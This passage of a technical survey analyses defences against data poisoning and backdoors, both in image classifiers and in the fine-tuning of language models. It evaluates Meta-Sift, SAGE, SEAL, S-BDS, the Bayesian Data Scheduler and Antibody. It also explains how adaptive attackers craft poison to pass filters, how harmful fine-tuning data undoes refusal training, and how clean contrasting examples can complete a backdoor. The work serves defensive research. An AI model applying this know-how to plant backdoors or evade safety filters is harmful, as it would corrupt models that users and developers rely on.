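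The result depends on the random order of the batches, so Meta-Sift repeats the training five times. Each of the five trained pairs of networks then assigns a weight to each image in its own randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of the data. Meta-Sift averages the five weights for each image and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

### What Meta-Sift selected

Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them in each of the twelve attack settings on CIFAR-10, and the results were the same at lower poisoning rates and at 40%. It did equally well on traffic signs, photographs of celebrities and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

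Selecting more images raises the risk of including poisoned ones. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift could pick about 4,000 clean images, a tenth of the data, when the attacker had flipped labels. Against the Narcissus attack, precision began to fall beyond about 2,000. Zeng and colleagues consider about 5% of the data generally safe to select, which is enough for most defences that need a trusted set but too little to train a good classifier.

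The perturbed copies make it possible to find a much larger clean set. In a test with 5% BadNets poison, the largest completely clean set had 5,170 images with five repetitions, 1,550 with one, and 280 without perturbation, which is too few for the defences that need 1,000. The split helps as well, since the other filters never produced a completely clean set of more than 150 images, with or without perturbation.

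On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift's five runs took about 500 seconds in total. Three of the other filters first need a fully trained model, which took 5,411 seconds to train, and self-influence then took another 19,832 seconds. The two simplest filters were faster than Meta-Sift, at 10 and 210 seconds.

The selected images also worked as a trusted set. When I-BAU used them, the success rate of the BadNets attack on traffic signs fell from 97.4% to 10.7%, compared with 12.6% when it used a set known to be clean. With images drawn at random from the poisoned data, the success rate was still 96.6%.

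### Does poison have to look different?

According to Zeng and colleagues, every poisoning attack shifts the data away from the clean distribution, so a model trained on clean data has a high loss on the poison. This is plausible for an image with a false label, but much less obvious for a slightly altered picture of a dog labelled "dog", which a model trained on clean data should usually classify correctly.

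In the example of the mean, suppose the poisoned point is 1.3 instead of 8. Training on the honest points, 1 and 1.2, gives a loss of 0.020 on the poison, but training on 1.2 and 1.3 gives a loss of 0.031 on the honest 1. The method would therefore keep the poison and leave out the honest 1, because 1 is farther from the mean of the other two points than 1.3 is.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor can look like a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some training images of cats without changing the labels, and the resulting model was more likely to classify any other object with a hat as a cat. An attacker may not even need to change the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a picture often makes a model trained on ImageNet classify it as a tennis ball. The researchers conclude that every defence against backdoors must make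 assumptions about the data or the attack.

A test by Han and colleagues suggests that Meta-Sift's scores do not clearly separate much of the poison from clean images. They used the method in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-scoring images from CIFAR-10 data that contained 500 correctly labelled poisoned images. This removed between 24 and 105 of the poisoned images, whereas random removal would have caught 10. The scores are therefore informative, but most of the poison ranked above many clean images. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* had already objected that finding poison this way requires a threshold or knowledge of how much poison there is.

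Meta-Sift can still succeed at its own task, because it only has to select the top 2% of CIFAR-10 to build a trusted set of 1,000 images. This can work even if the poison looks normal, as long as it looks less typical than the most typical clean images. The drawback is that the trusted set will probably consist of easy examples.

The assumption that most data are clean matters more. If the clean points are 1 and 1.2 and the poisoned points are 8 and 8, training on the clean pair gives a loss of 47.61 on the poisoned pair, and training on the poisoned pair gives a loss of 47.62 on the clean pair. The method chooses the pair that gives the higher loss, so it would choose the poisoned one. When Zeng and colleagues raised the share of poison to 50%, the selected sets contained between 24% and 63% as much poison as random selection would have.

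### An attacker who knows about Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers with access to all the data. One attacker added noise to the poisoned images, which cut their average loss on a model trained only on the clean data from 5.1 to 0.0015 and should have made them look clean. Another optimised the noise against five trained Sifters (Meta-Sift's pairs of networks) until they selected only poisoned images for the target class. In both cases, Meta-Sift trained new networks on the altered data and again selected 1,000 clean images.

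However, the noise had disabled some of the attacks. It cut Narcissus's success rate from 100% to below 10%, so the defence was filtering out poison that no longer worked. Only BadNets remained strong in both tests, at 89% and 92%.

The attackers also optimised against fixed networks, while the defender trained new ones on the altered data and then blurred and cropped the images. A stronger attacker would repeat the defender's training after each change, or look for noise that still works across many networks and crops. The researchers argue that optimising through several nested levels is difficult, and they leave open whether an attack could succeed. But attackers do not always need an exact solution. Defenders use the one-step look-ahead to approximate nested problems with little computation, and attackers could use it too.

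### Using verified poison as well

An inspection careful enough to certify clean examples should also expose a few poisoned ones, and SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, uses both. On CIFAR-10, its default verified set has 22 images from the poisoned training data: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

Since 22 examples are too few to fit a model, SAGE fits nothing to them. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection, turns each image into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to predict an image's class from the labels of similar images, so it learns to place images of the same class close together. SAGE then estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned as

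$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j g_j\,e^{\tau s_{ij}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $j$ runs over the verified images, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$ on a scale from −1 to 1, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image. A larger $\tau$ gives the most similar images more say. SAGE removes every image with an estimate of at least 0.5.

Suppose an image is equally similar to both poisons, and equally similar to all 20 clean images. SAGE removes it if its similarity to the poisons exceeds its similarity to the clean images by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. The paper gives $\tau$ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another for what seems to be the same set-up, so the required gap is either 0.18 or 0.65.

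Against three targeted attacks with correct labels, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed 770 to 1,000 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Before the defence, two of them had succeeded in at least 75%. Backdoors were harder to stop:

| Backdoor attack | Success without defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% |
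| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% |

The class balance of the clean examples mattered more than their number. When they covered every class, SAGE needed only two verified poisons to find most of the rest, and it removed about 200 clean images. When they were drawn at random, it needed about five verified poisons and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

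Verification takes more work than the figure of 22 would imply. Poison made up 1% of the training data, so a defender who inspected images at random and made no mistakes would still have to check about 200 to find two poisoned ones. Inspectors as unreliable as those in the human test would have to check about 1,400, and would also wrongly flag about 130 clean images.

SAGE's verified set can include poisoned images, but inspectors must label them correctly. If inspectors mistook two further poisons for clean images, an image equally similar to all four would score below 0.5, and SAGE would keep it. Han and colleagues did not test such mistakes or adaptive attackers. They suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two examples no longer represent the others, though this might weaken the attack.

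SAGE's network was not trained on the poisoned data, an advantage it shares with the public network that Dey and Islam used. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) similarly uses CLIP to separate a clean subset from poisoned training data. Defences succeeded in 35 of its tests with that subset and in 23 with a guaranteed clean set of 5% of the data. But the defender has to trust the outside network. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, and Wang and colleagues began their experiments with CLIP models that already had a backdoor.

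## Selecting fine-tuning data for language models

Companies such as OpenAI and Mistral let customers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on examples of a task that the customer uploads. Before offering a model, developers align it, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests. A few harmful examples in an upload can undo much of that alignment, whether the customer included them deliberately or by accident. Even harmless examples can weaken it.

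The provider often cannot read every example, but it already has a trusted set, namely the examples of safe answers that it used for alignment. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, use such a set to rank the customer's data. Each example $i$ gets a number $\omega_i$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\min_{\omega}\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\sigma_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \sigma_i=\frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_j}}.$$

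The loss $\ell_i$ is low when the model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens (pieces of words) in the response of example $i$. The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on the weighted customer data, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the fine-tuned model still fits the safe examples.

This is similar to the data hyper-cleaning that Franceschi and colleagues applied to handwritten digits, but SEAL uses the learned weights only to rank the examples. The provider then fine-tunes the original aligned model on a fixed share of the highest-ranked examples, such as the top 80%, weighting them equally.

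### A penalty in place of second derivatives

Computing the hypergradient by implicit differentiation or unrolling requires second derivatives, which take too much memory for a large language model. SEAL uses a penalty method instead. Write $G(\theta,\omega)=\sum_i\sigma_i\ell_i(\theta)$ for the inner loss. The difference between $G(\theta,\omega)$ and its lowest possible value is zero if $\theta$ solves the inner problem and positive otherwise, so it can serve as a penalty. SEAL minimises

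$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\gamma\Big[G(\theta,\omega)-\min_{\theta'}G(\theta',\omega)\Big]$$

over $\theta$ and $\omega$ together, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the closer $\theta$ has to be to a solution of the inner problem.

The minimum in the brackets does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient for $\theta$ is just a mixture of the ordinary gradients on safe and customer data. The minimum does depend on the weights. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that attain it. A small change in $\sigma_i$ also moves $\hat\theta$, but the slope of $G$ at its own minimum is zero, so this movement has no first-order effect on the value of $G$. Only the direct effect remains, which is $\ell_i(\hat\theta)$. This result is known as Danskin's theorem. The derivative of the whole objective with respect to $\sigma_i$ is therefore

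$$\gamma\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\hat\theta)\big).$$

SEAL can estimate this difference by training one copy of the model, $\theta$, on the safe examples and the weighted customer data, and another, $\hat\theta$, on the weighted customer data alone.

The example of the mean shows that the difference carries the same information as the hypergradient. The untrusted points are again 1, 1.2 and 8, all with weight 1, and the trusted value is 1.1. Fitting the untrusted points alone gives 3.4, and fitting them together with the trusted value, with $\gamma=0.5$, gives 2.825.

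| Point | Loss at 2.825 | Loss at 3.4 | Difference | Exact derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.88 | −1.21 | −1.84 |
| 1.2 | 1.32 | 2.42 | −1.10 | −1.69 |
| 8 | 13.39 | 10.58 | +2.81 | +3.53 |

The signs agree, so the outlier loses weight and the other two points gain weight. With $\gamma=0.99$ the differences are much smaller, but multiplying them by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=99$ gives −1.83, −1.68 and 3.52, which almost match the exact derivatives.

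In practice SEAL stays far from that limit. In the Llama-3-8B experiment, Shen and colleagues started $\gamma$ at 0 and raised it by 0.03 in each of three epochs, so the safe loss always had a coefficient above 0.9. The copy that learns from both sources is therefore close to a model trained on the safe data alone. Such small values of $\gamma$ still give the right signs in the example of the mean, but the theory does little to guarantee this for a neural network.

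### How one example loses weight

If an example has a loss of 2.0 under the safety-fitted copy and 0.5 under the other copy, the difference is 1.5, so the update lowers the example's weight. The model can learn this response easily, but not while also fitting the safe examples, which suggests that the two conflict. If the data set has four examples with a weight of 0.25 each, one step of size 1 on this example lowers its weight to 0.19 and raises the others to 0.27. If the two losses were swapped, the same step would raise the example's weight to 0.33.

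Training a second copy of a large model takes a lot of extra memory, so Shen and colleagues also propose a version that doesn't need one. They reason that a model with far more parameters than there are examples could fit all the customer data almost perfectly. In that case $\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is close to zero for every example, so the update can use $\ell_i(\theta)$ alone.

This version can penalise examples for being hard. With softmax weights, a full gradient step lowers $\omega_i$ if the example's loss is above the weighted average and raises it if the loss is below. In the full version, the same rule applies to the difference between the two losses. Four invented examples with equal weights show how the versions can disagree:

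| Example | Loss, safety-fitted copy | Loss, other copy | Full version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and safe | 0.4 | 0.3 | gains weight | gains weight |
| Hard and safe | 2.0 | 1.9 | gains weight | loses weight |
| Unsafe | 2.0 | 0.5 | loses weight | loses weight |
| Unsafe but predictable | 0.9 | 0.2 | loses weight | gains weight |

The version that omits the second copy's loss gives a difficult proof and a harmful answer the same weight if both have a loss of 2.0, and it raises the weight of a harmful answer whose wording is easy to predict. This omission would do no harm if the second copy's loss were the same for every example, even if it were well above zero, because softmax weights depend only on differences between examples. It causes problems when some responses are inherently harder to predict than others, as is normal in language.

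The assumption of a near-perfect fit is also doubtful in the main experiments. Shen and colleagues say it is reasonable for full fine-tuning, but for the larger models they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. On Llama-3-8B this left 6.9 million trainable parameters for 112,000 examples, or about 62 per example.

All of SEAL's main results come from the version that needs less computation, and Shen and colleagues report no comparison with the full version. Among the lowest-ranked examples they print from the Llama-3 experiment, one is a question about training a dog to attack people, with an answer that goes along with the idea. Another asks for a sentence saying that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels, and the answer is correct and harmless. A few examples cannot show how common such mistakes are, but the ranking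 evidently measures something besides safety.

### SEAL's results

In the main experiments, the customer data combined 90,000 general instructions with answers from the SlimOrca collection and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The safe set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca.

Shen and colleagues compared SEAL with random selection and with DSIR, which selects examples whose words and phrases resemble those of the safe set. All three methods kept 80% of the data. They also tested SafeInstr, which keeps all the data and adds safety examples amounting to 2% to 3% of it. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, so 50 means no improvement. HH contains conversations that test both helpfulness and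 harmlessness, and HEx-PHI contains harmful requests.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, HH | Llama-3-8B, SlimOrca | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B, HH | Merlinite-7B, SlimOrca | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
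| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

Averaged over the three tests, SEAL beat random selection by 8.5 points on Llama-3 and 9.7 on Merlinite. On SlimOrca, which represents the customer's own kind of task, it also did slightly better than training on everything, so if it discarded hard examples, that did not seriously hurt performance. Adding a few safety examples to the selected data further improved both models' answers to harmful requests. On a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, SEAL won 62.2% of the HH comparisons, but random selection was slightly better on HEx-PHI, at 55.5% against 54.5%.

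A win rate does not show how many harmful answers remain, because a model can win many comparisons with small improvements in its refusals. In one comparison in Shen and colleagues' paper, both models decline to help break into a company's database, but the losing one adds that online tutorials teach hacking.

Some of the improvement in safety comes from training on less data. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the examples, random selection raised Merlinite's average win rate on the two safety tests by 15.2 points, while SEAL raised it by 14.2 or 14.5, depending on which small model ranked the data. A model that trains for fewer steps probably stays closer to its aligned starting point. With 80% of the examples kept, SEAL did much better than random selection, raising the win rate by 15.7 or 19.1 points compared with 5.0.

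The 80% cutoff suited this data set unusually well because unsafe exchanges made up 19.6% of the customer data. A perfect ranking would have removed all of them and almost nothing else. A provider would not normally know the share of unsafe exchanges when choosing a cutoff.

A larger concern is that SEAL may have learned mainly to tell SlimOrca from red-teaming conversations, because the safe set was as big as the customer data and came from the same collection as its harmless part. DSIR can exploit the same difference by counting phrases, and SEAL's clear lead on the safety tests suggests that SEAL does more than that. But a provider with 112,000 clean examples of the customer's own task could simply fine-tune on those, which Shen and colleagues did not test.

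One test of SEAL used 49,900 harmless examples from OpenOrca as the customer data and the same number from a different collection, Alpaca, as the safe set. Selection kept 90% of the customer data. On average, SEAL scored 1.5 points higher than fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on all the customer data, and random selection scored 0.8 points higher. A small gain is not surprising, since the customer data contained little unsafe material to remove.

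Training the selector is slow. On one graphics processor, it took 14 hours with one small model and 20 with the other, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning Merlinite on all the data. The ranking transfers between models, so a provider can rank a data set with a small model and fine-tune several larger ones on the selected data.

### A medical version with more even weights

In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt SEAL to medical advice. Their data come from HealthCareMagic, a collection of about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. The harm comes from the doctors' own answers rather than from an attacker. In one exchange, a patient with pain and a swollen neck after root canal treatment asks whether it is safe to fly and dive the next day. The doctor sees no need to postpone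 the trip and gives doses for an antibiotic and painkillers without asking about allergies. Shi and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rate all the answers, and it rated only 28% as relatively safe.

S-BDS (Scalable Bilevel Data Selection) addresses a weakness in SEAL's weights. Training SEAL's selector on the SlimOrca and red-teaming data with Llama-3.1-8B gave the top 5% of examples 42% of the total weight and the top 20% of examples 64%. This makes the ranking of the other examples unreliable, because the softmax gradient for an example is proportional to its weight. If an example's weight falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, its updates become a hundred times smaller, and it can get stuck at a rank determined almost entirely by a few early batches. If a provider keeps 80% of the data, the cutoff falls among these low-weight examples.

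S-BDS adds an entropy term to the outer objective:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i\log\sigma_i.$$

The sum is lowest when all weights are equal. For four examples, it is −1.39 with equal weights and −0.17 if one example has a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Minimising the objective therefore spreads the weight unless concentrating it lowers the other losses enough. With $\lambda=1$, the share of the weight held by the top 5% of examples fell from 42% to 13%, and that of the top 20% fell from 64% to 37%. The extra computation is negligible. S-BDS otherwise uses the version of SEAL that needs less computation, so it can still misidentify hard examples as unsafe.

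For the medical experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 answers to make them safer. Five clinicians checked 25,000 of these, which became the safe set. The candidate pool combined the 20,000 unchecked rewrites with 5,000 original answers that had high harm ratings. As before, each selection method kept 80% of the pool, matching its share of safer data.

The health score measures the quality of answers on HealthBench, a test that grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. The safe rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated safe, across 466 risky patient questions. On a sample of 480 answers, GPT-4's ratings agreed with clinicians' 89% of the time. LESS, another method in the table, is related to the one-step look-ahead and ranks examples by how closely their gradients match those of the safe set.

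| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, health score | Llama-3.1-8B, safe rate | Qwen3-8B, health score | Qwen3-8B, safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 15.1 | 57.3 | 30.8 | 79.8 |
| Random selection | 14.6 | 62.9 | 31.2 | 81.8 |
| DSIR | 17.0 | 62.7 | 32.4 | 81.3 |
| LESS | 16.5 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 82.0 |
| SEAL | 18.9 | 64.7 | 31.3 | 82.6 |
| S-BDS | 19.0 | 69.3 | 31.8 | 85.6 |

S-BDS had the highest safe rate on both models without lowering the health score. It beat SEAL by 4.6 points on Llama and 3.0 on Qwen, or about 22 and 14 more safe answers out of 466. Shi and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so some of this lead could be due to chance, although the improvement on both models is encouraging.

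They also combined the safe set with the 20,000 selected examples and mixed this safer data with 50,000 unscreened exchanges. The first column of the table below shows the chance that each training example came from the safer data.

| Share of safer data | Llama-3.1-8B, health score | Llama-3.1-8B, safe rate | Qwen3-8B, health score | Qwen3-8B, safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.9 | 38.0 | 33.5 | 69.7 |
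| 25% | 20.5 | 42.7 | 33.9 | 71.9 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 55.6 | 34.2 | 78.5 |
| 75% | 20.1 | 64.2 | 33.2 | 82.6 |
| 100% | 19.8 | 74.7 | 33.0 | 86.3 |

Safety and medical quality improved together up to an equal mixture. Beyond that, safety continued to improve, but the answers became slightly worse. Training only on the safer data gave the highest safe rates in the study. However, Shi and colleagues did not train a model on the 25,000 checked examples alone, so it is unclear how much the selected examples added.

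Shi and colleagues present S-BDS as a way to avoid having clinicians review every candidate. But in this experiment the safe set was as large as the candidate pool, and clinicians reviewed each safe example three times. That effort would have been enough to check the whole pool by hand. The method would save work only if a provider reused the safe set for many pools, or if a much smaller safe set worked nearly as well.

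### Weighting during fine-tuning instead of filtering before it

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, propose the Bayesian Data Scheduler. They treat the example weights and the model's parameters as unknown quantities and estimate their probability distribution, given the customer data and a set of safe answers to harmful requests. The algorithm does this by taking gradient steps with a little random noise added. Apart from the noise and a term for prior assumptions, its update to the example weights is the same as SEAL's, including the shortcut that drops the second copy.

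The main practical difference from SEAL is that Hu and colleagues discard no customer data. They train the model on the safe examples and the weighted customer data together, and the provider delivers that model. This avoids SEAL's fixed cutoff, which they criticise because a provider does not know how much of the data is harmful. If a provider keeps 80% of 1,000 examples and only 50 are harmful, it discards at least 150 good ones, even with a perfect ranking. If 400 are harmful, at least 200 of them remain, so at least a quarter of the training data is harmful.

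In their main test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They also used 1,000 safe examples. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to harmful requests that were flagged by a moderation model. Lisa, one of the comparison methods, alternates between safe and customer data without weighting individual examples. Booster simulates harmful fine-tuning to prepare the model before the customer's data arrive.

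| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.3 | 33.7 | 61.7 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 23.7 | 39.1 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 8.3 | 25.5 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Lisa also trains on safe examples, so the large gap between it and the scheduler suggests that the weights matter. With 90% harmful data, the scheduler's score was still 1.5%, compared with 75.9% for Booster. The scheduler also worked with a trusted set of only 100 safe examples, scoring 1.7% with 10% harmful data.

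Film reviews suit a loss-based method because the correct response is a single word that the model soon learns to predict. School mathematics problems are a better test of whether the method gives hard examples too little weight. With 10% harmful data, accuracy on these problems was 18.3% with the scheduler and 15.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. So if the scheduler did reduce the weight on hard examples, the reduction was not large enough to cancel the method's benefits.

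Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, raise another objection to SEAL. Its outer variables belong to particular examples, so a provider has to train a new selector for every upload, even though most customers' data sets are used only once. SEAL's ranking can be reused with another model, but not with another data set. They also object that SEAL uses a fixed cutoff and keeps the same ranking throughout fine-tuning, even as the model changes.

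Hu and colleagues had already offered a remedy for the first problem, a version of their scheduler that trains a small language model to compute each example's weight, much as DS3L does for images. When this model was trained on film reviews and applied to news articles without retraining, it kept the harmful score at 2.8%.

Antibody has no outer problem at all. Before the customer's data arrive, the provider trains the aligned model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. During fine-tuning, each example $x_i$ with response $y_i$ gets the score

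$$r_i=\log\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i)}{P(\text{refusal}\mid x_i)},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the current model assigns to a response. A softmax over the batch turns the scores into weights. If a batch has two examples with scores of 2 and −1, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. An aligned model should find a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, which gives the harmful example a low score. Comparing the answer with a refusal may also protect hard examples, because a difficult mathematics problem makes the exact answer unlikely but gives the model little reason to refuse.

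When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Antibody had an average harmful score of 7.0% across four tasks, compared with 15.3% for Lisa, 19.0% for Booster and 33.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Antibody's harmful score was below 1.5% on three of the tasks, but on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it was 24.2%, compared with 11.4% for Lisa.

In a test on the mathematics problems, Nguyen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time:

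| Method | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| With preparation for small harmful gradients | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| With example weights as well | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| With extra training on refusals as well | 1.2 | 15.1 |

The weights provide much of the protection, but they lower accuracy by about two points. Unlike SEAL and the scheduler, the method also needs harmful examples to prepare the model.

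These studies do not show which defence is best. The main experiments with Antibody include neither SEAL nor the scheduler, and Hu and colleagues' main comparison omits SEAL. Nguyen and colleagues found overlaps between the alignment, attack and test data used in earlier studies, and made new, separate sets. Hu and colleagues largely followed the set-up of one of those earlier studies, so their scores may be somewhat inflated. However, their defence kept the harmful score below 2% when the harmful data came from two unrelated collections.

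Nguyen and colleagues describe GradShield, a filter that also avoids a fixed cutoff. It scores each example, including those that look harmless, by how much harm the example would do in fine-tuning, and removes those that score above a threshold that adapts to the data.

### Poison that works only with clean data

Attackers can also write harmful data to pass a filter, as Nguyen and colleagues note in describing Virus, an attack on moderation filters. A more basic difficulty for selection is that an example's effect depends on the rest of the data. In principle, poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor when the training data also includes clean, contrasting examples.

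A small regression shows how a model can fit a poisoned example and still behave well on new prompts. Suppose a model scores each prompt by adding up the weights of its features, and misbehaves if the score is above 0.5. One poisoned example has a trigger, nine ordinary features such as its topic and format, and a target score of 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, which are 0.1 for each of the ten features. A typical new prompt shares only one of the ordinary features, so it scores 0.1 without the trigger and 0.2 with it, and the model behaves well in both cases.

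If the data also includes a clean example with the same nine ordinary features, no trigger and a target of 0, the ordinary features can no longer explain the poisoned example's target. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 1 for the trigger and 0 for everything else.

| Training data | Weight of the trigger | Typical prompt without trigger | Typical prompt with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
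| Poisoned example only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Poisoned and clean examples | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model has learned from the clean example that only the trigger matters. A person checking the example would find nothing wrong, because its target is correct.

When the trusted set does not contain the trigger, the outer problem favours keeping the clean example that completes the backdoor. For a typical trusted prompt with a correct score of 0, half the squared error is 0.005 when the model trains on the poisoned example alone, and zero when it also trains on the clean one. Once the clean example is in the training data, the trusted loss is already at its minimum, so the hypergradient does not lower the weight of the poisoned example.

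## What a small trusted set can and cannot reveal

A better optimiser can't extract more information from the trusted set than the set contains. Some attacks affect too few inputs to show up in a few hundred examples, and others have no measurable effect on clean examples.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of all inputs and the defender measures its error on 200 trusted examples. The result varies from one random sample to another, with a standard error of

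$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{200}}\approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points. If an attack makes the model fail on a further 0.1% of inputs, the true error rises to 10.1%, a change about 20 times smaller than the standard error. The defender would need 360,000 trusted examples to bring the standard error down to half the size of that change.

Comparing two models on the same examples removes much of the sampling noise, because the models make mostly the same mistakes. However, the comparison can show the harm only if the trusted set contains an affected input. If one input in 1,000 is affected, a random set of 200 examples has an 82% chance of containing none, and the defender would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. When an attack targets a single photograph, the share of affected inputs is practically zero, so collecting more examples at random won't help.

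### Choosing among many settings

When the defender picks the setting with the lowest trusted loss, some settings look good only by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits this effect. For one fixed model and $m$ trusted examples, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to at least one of $T$ models is at most $T$ times as large. Setting the total to 5% and solving for $t$ gives the margin of error

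$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40\,T)}{2m}}.$$

With 200 trusted examples, the margin depends on the choice as follows:

| What the defender chooses | Number of options | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed model) | 1 | 0.10 |
| One of 20 penalty strengths | 20 | 0.13 |
| Which of 10 contributors to keep | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| Which of 1,000 examples to keep | $2^{1000}$ | 1.32 |

An error rate is always between 0 and 1, so a margin of 1.32 is uninformative. The defender would need about 21,000 trusted examples to reduce the margin to 0.13, even though there are only 1,000 untrusted examples to choose among.

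The calculation assumes that the trusted examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model will face, and that the candidate models do not depend on those examples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied an attacker who can read the trusted set. Such an attacker breaks the second assumption, because the poison then depends on the trusted examples, and so does every model trained on it.

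Learning example weights may still work when the margin is above 1. The union bound counts the risk of a misleading result separately for each of the $2^{1000}$ choices, but many of them produce almost the same model, and a gradient search tries only a few. The one-step look-ahead of Ren, Zeng and colleagues worked well with 100 trusted images and about 50,000 untrusted ones.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive a bound that does not depend on the number of options. If replacing one trusted example changes the final model's loss by at most $\beta$ on average, the average gap between the trusted loss and the expected loss on new data is also at most $\beta$. For a gradient search, their bound on $\beta$ is proportional to $1/m$, but it grows with the number of outer steps and, in the worst case, exponentially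 with the number of inner steps. Long optimisation therefore increases the risk of overfitting, but a search that stops too early may not have found good outer variables. When the defender instead chooses among $T$ fixed settings, the bound on the gap grows only with $\sqrt{\log T}$.

Bao and colleagues tested this on 2,000 handwritten digits, about half of them mislabelled, with 200 trusted images. After many inner and outer steps of gradient search, the trusted loss kept falling while the test loss rose. A random search over example weights did not overfit, but its trusted loss was clearly higher and its test loss was also higher, so the gradient search was still useful. With fewer outer variables, the two methods reached similar trusted losses, but the gradient search did worse on the test data. Penalising large parameters in the inner problem or large outer variables in the outer problem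 usually reduced the overfitting.

### Backdoors that leave the trusted loss unchanged

In the road-sign example, no number of clean signs could reveal the effect of the sticker. Learning example weights does not remove this problem. Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1 x+\theta_2 z$, where $x$ is an ordinary feature and $z$ is 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. There are three untrusted records:

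| Record | $x$ | $z$ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Poisoned | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the model fits all three records exactly when $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=2$. If the poisoned record has zero weight, the smallest parameters that fit the other two are $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$. The trusted records have no trigger, so both models predict $x$ for them and have the same trusted loss. But for an input with $x=-1$ and the trigger, the backdoored model predicts 1 and the clean one predicts −1.

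The outer problem compares weightings only by their trusted loss, so when a clean and a poisoned weighting tie, even an exact solution gives the defender no reason to prefer the clean one. Exact ties are rare in practice because poison usually changes predictions on clean inputs slightly, but the difference in loss may be too small to measure, and it can favour the poisoned weighting. In one semi-supervised experiment by Shejwalkar and colleagues, accuracy on clean images was higher with the backdoor than without it.

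Breaking the tie requires some other information, such as a trusted record with the trigger and the correct target, which I-BAU tries to construct.

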